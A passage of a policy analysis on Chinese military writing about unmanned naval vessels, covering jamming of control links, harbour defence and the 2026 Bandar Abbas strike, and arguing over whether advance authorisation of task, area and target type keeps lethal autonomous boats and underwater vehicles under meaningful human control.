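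Much of the Magura's success came from surprise. Its radar cross-section, a measure of how large an object appears on radar, is 0.01 square metres, about the same as a small bird's. Detection range varies with the fourth root of this number, so a radar that can pick up a 10-square-metre target at 20 km would first detect the Magura at about 3.6 km, or closer if waves hid it. At 40 knots, the boat would cover 3.6 km in just under three minutes.

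Chinese analysts also see limits to unmanned boats. They write that all of Ukraine's successful boat attacks were surprise attacks at night, and that the boats may do much worse against a prepared defender. Small boats carry little fuel and handle rough water badly, so they are better suited to coastal waters. Further out, they would need a crewed ship to carry them, and an enemy could find that ship more easily than the boats.

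The main limit on human control is the communications link. According to the two articles that Cheung and Au cite on this point, including one by Tan Fuguo and colleagues from August 2025, today's boat swarms are not fully automated and still need people to steer them by microwave link. If an enemy jams the link, the boats may stop working or become uncontrollable. Remote control can also reveal a boat's position. Russia, for example, has a monitoring system that finds boats by tracing their control signals.

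A boat that steers itself in radio silence avoids both problems. This gives commanders a strong military reason for more autonomy, even if they would prefer to keep a person involved.

When a boat can "work without a link", who chooses the target depends on when the link fails. Suppose an operator sees a warship 5 km away on the boat's camera, selects it, and then loses the link. At 35 knots the boat needs less than five minutes to get there, and software that keeps it pointed at the same ship is carrying out a decision a person has just made. If the link fails before anyone has seen a target, the software has to find and choose one.

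Cheung and Au report that most current shipboard jammers are designed for low-angle threats that skim the sea, and perform poorly against satellite signals from high in the sky. A navy with good satellite links could therefore keep an operator involved in some attacks for longer than the Ukrainian lesson suggests.

### Harbours, and the strike on Bandar Abbas

China's own ports are exposed to the same kind of attack. In January 2024, three PLA Navy analysts published "How to Defend Harbors Against USVs?" in *Naval and Merchant Ships*, a popular defence magazine. According to *What Chinese Navy planners are learning* (Goldstein, 2024), the analysts saw advantages in unmanned boats that include low cost, concealment and the potential to operate autonomously. They warned that a boat's warhead can be more powerful than a missile's, and that cheap boats could attack together in "wolf groups".

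Chinese authors have proposed earlier warning, physical barriers, jamming and gunfire as defences. Barriers worked at Sevastopol, according to Cheung and Au, but they obstruct friendly ships, and China's coast is too long to block. Automatic close-range guns are cheaper to fire than missiles but run out of ammunition quickly. Jamming is also cheap, but it is much less effective against a boat that can finish its attack on its own.

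In July 2026 the United States used three unmanned boats to strike the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, reportedly destroying a midget submarine. On 13 July US Central Command released footage of the strike. The manufacturer, Saronic, says the 7.3-metre Corsair boats can continue a mission if their communications link fails. Wei (2026) reports in *What can China learn from the US sea drone strike* that Chinese analysts responded by urging the PLA to strengthen its harbour defences quickly. They were mainly worried that ordinary defences have difficulty detecting fast, low boats.

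The strike is a good argument for better harbour defences but a poor one for letting software choose targets, because a person can select a submarine at a known base from a photograph before the boats leave. If the boats start 100 km away and travel at 30 knots, they arrive less than two hours after that decision. Zhao and Su accept that older, pre-programmed machines could attack fixed targets.

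Defenders may have more reason to automate than attackers. A harbour commander with three minutes' warning can consider one approaching boat and order the guns to fire. With 20 boats, the commander has nine seconds for each. If the guns fire automatically, the commander can still decide when to switch them on and which waters to close to other traffic, but has to do so before the boats appear.

### How much weight the texts carry

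| Kind of text | Examples | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry statement | Jiang Bin, March 2026 | China's public principle, in general terms |
| Official navy newspaper | Zhao and Su; Zhang Long | Ideas the navy is willing to teach its own people |
| Work by military academy staff | Zhang and Dong; Ma and colleagues | Ideas under study, by people who may advise the forces |
| Engineering and industry journals | Zhang Jiakui and colleagues; the 2026 warship review | What engineers and shipbuilders think is possible or worth building |
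| Popular magazines and television | The harbour-defence article; Wei Dongxu | Arguments that reach the public, sometimes from well-placed authors |

None of these is a rule for firing. The outlet and the author can also differ in authority, as with the harbour article, which navy analysts wrote for a popular magazine. Cheung and Au describe Zhang Jiakui and colleagues as experts from China State Shipbuilding, which would gain from a large order for unmanned boats. That is a reason to check their optimistic figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

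Chinese authors often build on American ideas, which also makes their writing harder to interpret. Zhang and Dong take their picture of future naval war from the US Navy's concept of "distributed maritime operations", in which a fleet spreads out its ships and weapons. They write that crewed ships will stay back and unmanned ones will go forward, but this may be a recommendation for China, a prediction of what the enemy will do, or both.

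### Is it enough to choose the task, area and target type?

The phrase "authority given beforehand" reflects a broader argument that a person who sets the task, the area and the type of target has made the important choices. On this view, the weapon remains under human control even if software later selects the ship and the time of attack.

Mines and torpedoes support this argument. Zhang and Dong note that since the Second World War underwater weapons have commonly used acoustic homing to search for, follow and attack ships automatically. A homing torpedo makes its final turn without human approval. Zhang and Dong also describe the homing mine, which can lie hidden for a long time and then pursue a ship over a long distance. They call it a fairly ideal underwater weapon, though too expensive to lay by the tens of thousands. CNAS (2021), a Washington research centre, records that the American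 military has also deployed weapons that operate autonomously through every step of an engagement.

If a homing mine is under human control while it waits for months, it is hard to see why adding a propeller should end that control. An even older precedent is the captains who, before radio, spent months at sea under written orders. 范 (2025) writes that current research aims for an unmanned boat that understands its situation and weighs risks "like an experienced captain" (像经验丰富的船长那样), but is discussing waves, obstacles and breakdowns, not weapons. A captain under written orders could also see that a ship was carrying refugees or trying to surrender, and the admirals who wrote the orders relied on that judgement.

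The main objection is that an armed vehicle searches far more sea than a torpedo. In Zhang and Dong's worked example, the torpedo's sonar reaches 1,187 m. On a straight 20 km run at 40 knots, it would search about 47 square kilometres in 16 minutes. A vehicle that can hear ships 5 nautical miles away and patrols at 4 knots for two weeks could search about 46,000 square kilometres, nearly a thousand times as much, if it never crossed its own path. Also, a crew usually fires a torpedo at a ship it has already detected, but the officer who sends out the vehicle has seen none of the ships it will meet.

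Some vessels may soon stay at sea for longer than two weeks. Yunzhou's "Blue Whale", launched in September 2025, can travel on the surface or stay submerged for over a month, according to Cheung and Au.

Mines wait at least as long, but in one place. A government can warn ships away from a minefield, but to warn them away from a vehicle it would have to close the whole patrol area. The law has long treated movement as a danger. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines bans anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose, and drifting mines that stay live for more than an hour after the user loses control of them. The convention accepted weapons that explode with no person present, but limited where and for how long those weapons could do so.

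The software also has to apply the officer's target description to every passing ship, and it can make mistakes even if the description is excellent. Suppose 50 merchant ships a day pass a vehicle in a busy channel, or 700 in two weeks. If the software wrongly classifies one merchant ship in 1,000 as a target, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in that time is about 50%.

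An enemy can also exploit the description. Zhang and Dong want their decoy vehicles to imitate a ship's sound, magnetism and pressure to set off mines and divert torpedoes. Similar decoys might make an armed vehicle waste its weapons. An officer who approved the target type two weeks earlier can't notice the deception, as an operator who could see the contact's behaviour might.

Defenders of prior authorisation can answer much of this criticism by narrowing the permission. In the channel example, shortening it from two weeks to two days cuts the chance of a mistaken attack from about 50% to about 10%. If the vehicle can measure a target's depth reliably, a rule against firing at anything on the surface would exclude almost all merchant ships, though friendly submarines would still be at risk.

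| Limit | What it costs | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Targets are safe outside it | Ma and colleagues assign vehicles to ports and channels, but for tactical reasons |
| Time | The vehicle becomes useless when permission expires | Neither Ma and colleagues nor Zhang and Dong |
| Target type | The vehicle ignores other valuable targets | Ma and colleagues focus on submarines; Zhang and Dong's swarm attacks unmanned vessels |
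| Recall at each contact | Frequent surfacing makes the vehicle easier to find | Ma and colleagues describe surfacing for instructions, which would allow it |
| No firing without contact | Targets may escape while the vehicle asks | Neither; Ma and colleagues come closest when a vehicle reports to a crewed submarine, which attacks |

The Chinese authors mention several of these limits, but mostly as part of a plan of attack. In their passage on authority given beforehand, Zhao and Su attach no conditions to it, and Ma and colleagues hold that an armed vehicle must complete the attack decision itself. This may reflect their subject more than their views, since an author explaining how to win a battle has little reason to discuss when to hold fire. But without such limits, Jiang Bin's principle cannot constrain a vehicle that is out of contact.

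Banning vehicles from firing while out of contact would best protect human control, but a vehicle that lost its link could not fire at all. A navy might accept that on routine peacetime patrols and drop the ban in war. A vehicle that left under wartime rules could then sink a ship after a ceasefire if it was out of contact when the ceasefire began, while one that left under the peacetime ban would hold its fire if war broke out before it regained contact.
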